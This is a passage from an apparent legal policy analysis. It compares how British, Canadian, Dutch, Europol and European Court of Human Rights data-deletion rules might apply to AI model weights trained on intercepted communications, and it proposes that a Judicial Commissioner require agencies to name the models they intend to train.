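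In the Swedish case, the country had rules for destroying personal data, but no clear rule for destroying intercepted material that contained none. The court counted this as a defect, because such material can still affect the right to private correspondence, including that of organizations. This could matter for weights, because a government that defended keeping a model by arguing that its weights were not personal data would also have to explain why they were not intercepted material.

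Neither judgment dealt with trained models, and the court leaves countries some choice in how they write their rules. It would be more likely to object to a complete absence of rules than to require deletion in every case. A country that trained models on intercepts without a published rule on how long it could keep the models would be taking a legal risk.

### How the rules differ for the same model

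If each agency fine-tunes a model on a million messages, deletes the messages on time and keeps the model, the strength of the case for changing or deleting the weights depends on the wording of that agency's rules.

| Rules | What has to go | Case for including the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, low-privacy datasets | All copies, extracts and summaries | Strong if someone can recover the records |
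| Britain, bulk interception | Copies, and summaries that identify themselves as coming from the warrant | Weak, because weights have no such label |
| Canada, CSIS | Datasets that CSIS has no authority to keep | Doubtful under the dataset law, better under the 2016 ruling |
| Netherlands | Data that the services did not find relevant in time | Open, but one claim of relevance for everything is unlikely to be enough |
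| Europol research projects | Personal data, when the project or retention period ends | Depends on whether the weights contain personal data |
| European Court of Human Rights | Intercepted material, under clear domestic rules | Requires a clear rule but does not specify one for models |

The British code on low-privacy datasets is the clearest guide for a model that can recite the bookkeeper's email, because its test is whether the data can still be accessed, but it is also the code least likely to apply to her email. The Canadian ruling is more helpful for a model that reveals only that she wrote to the freight agent, because it concerned that kind of information.

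Europol's duty to describe how it trained an algorithm may be more useful in practice than any of the deletion rules, if the description identifies the training data precisely. Britain could ask for the same without new legislation. An agency applying for approval already has to tell a Judicial Commissioner how it will use a dataset, so the commissioner could ask it to name each model it intends to train and explain what will happen to that model when permission to keep the data ends.
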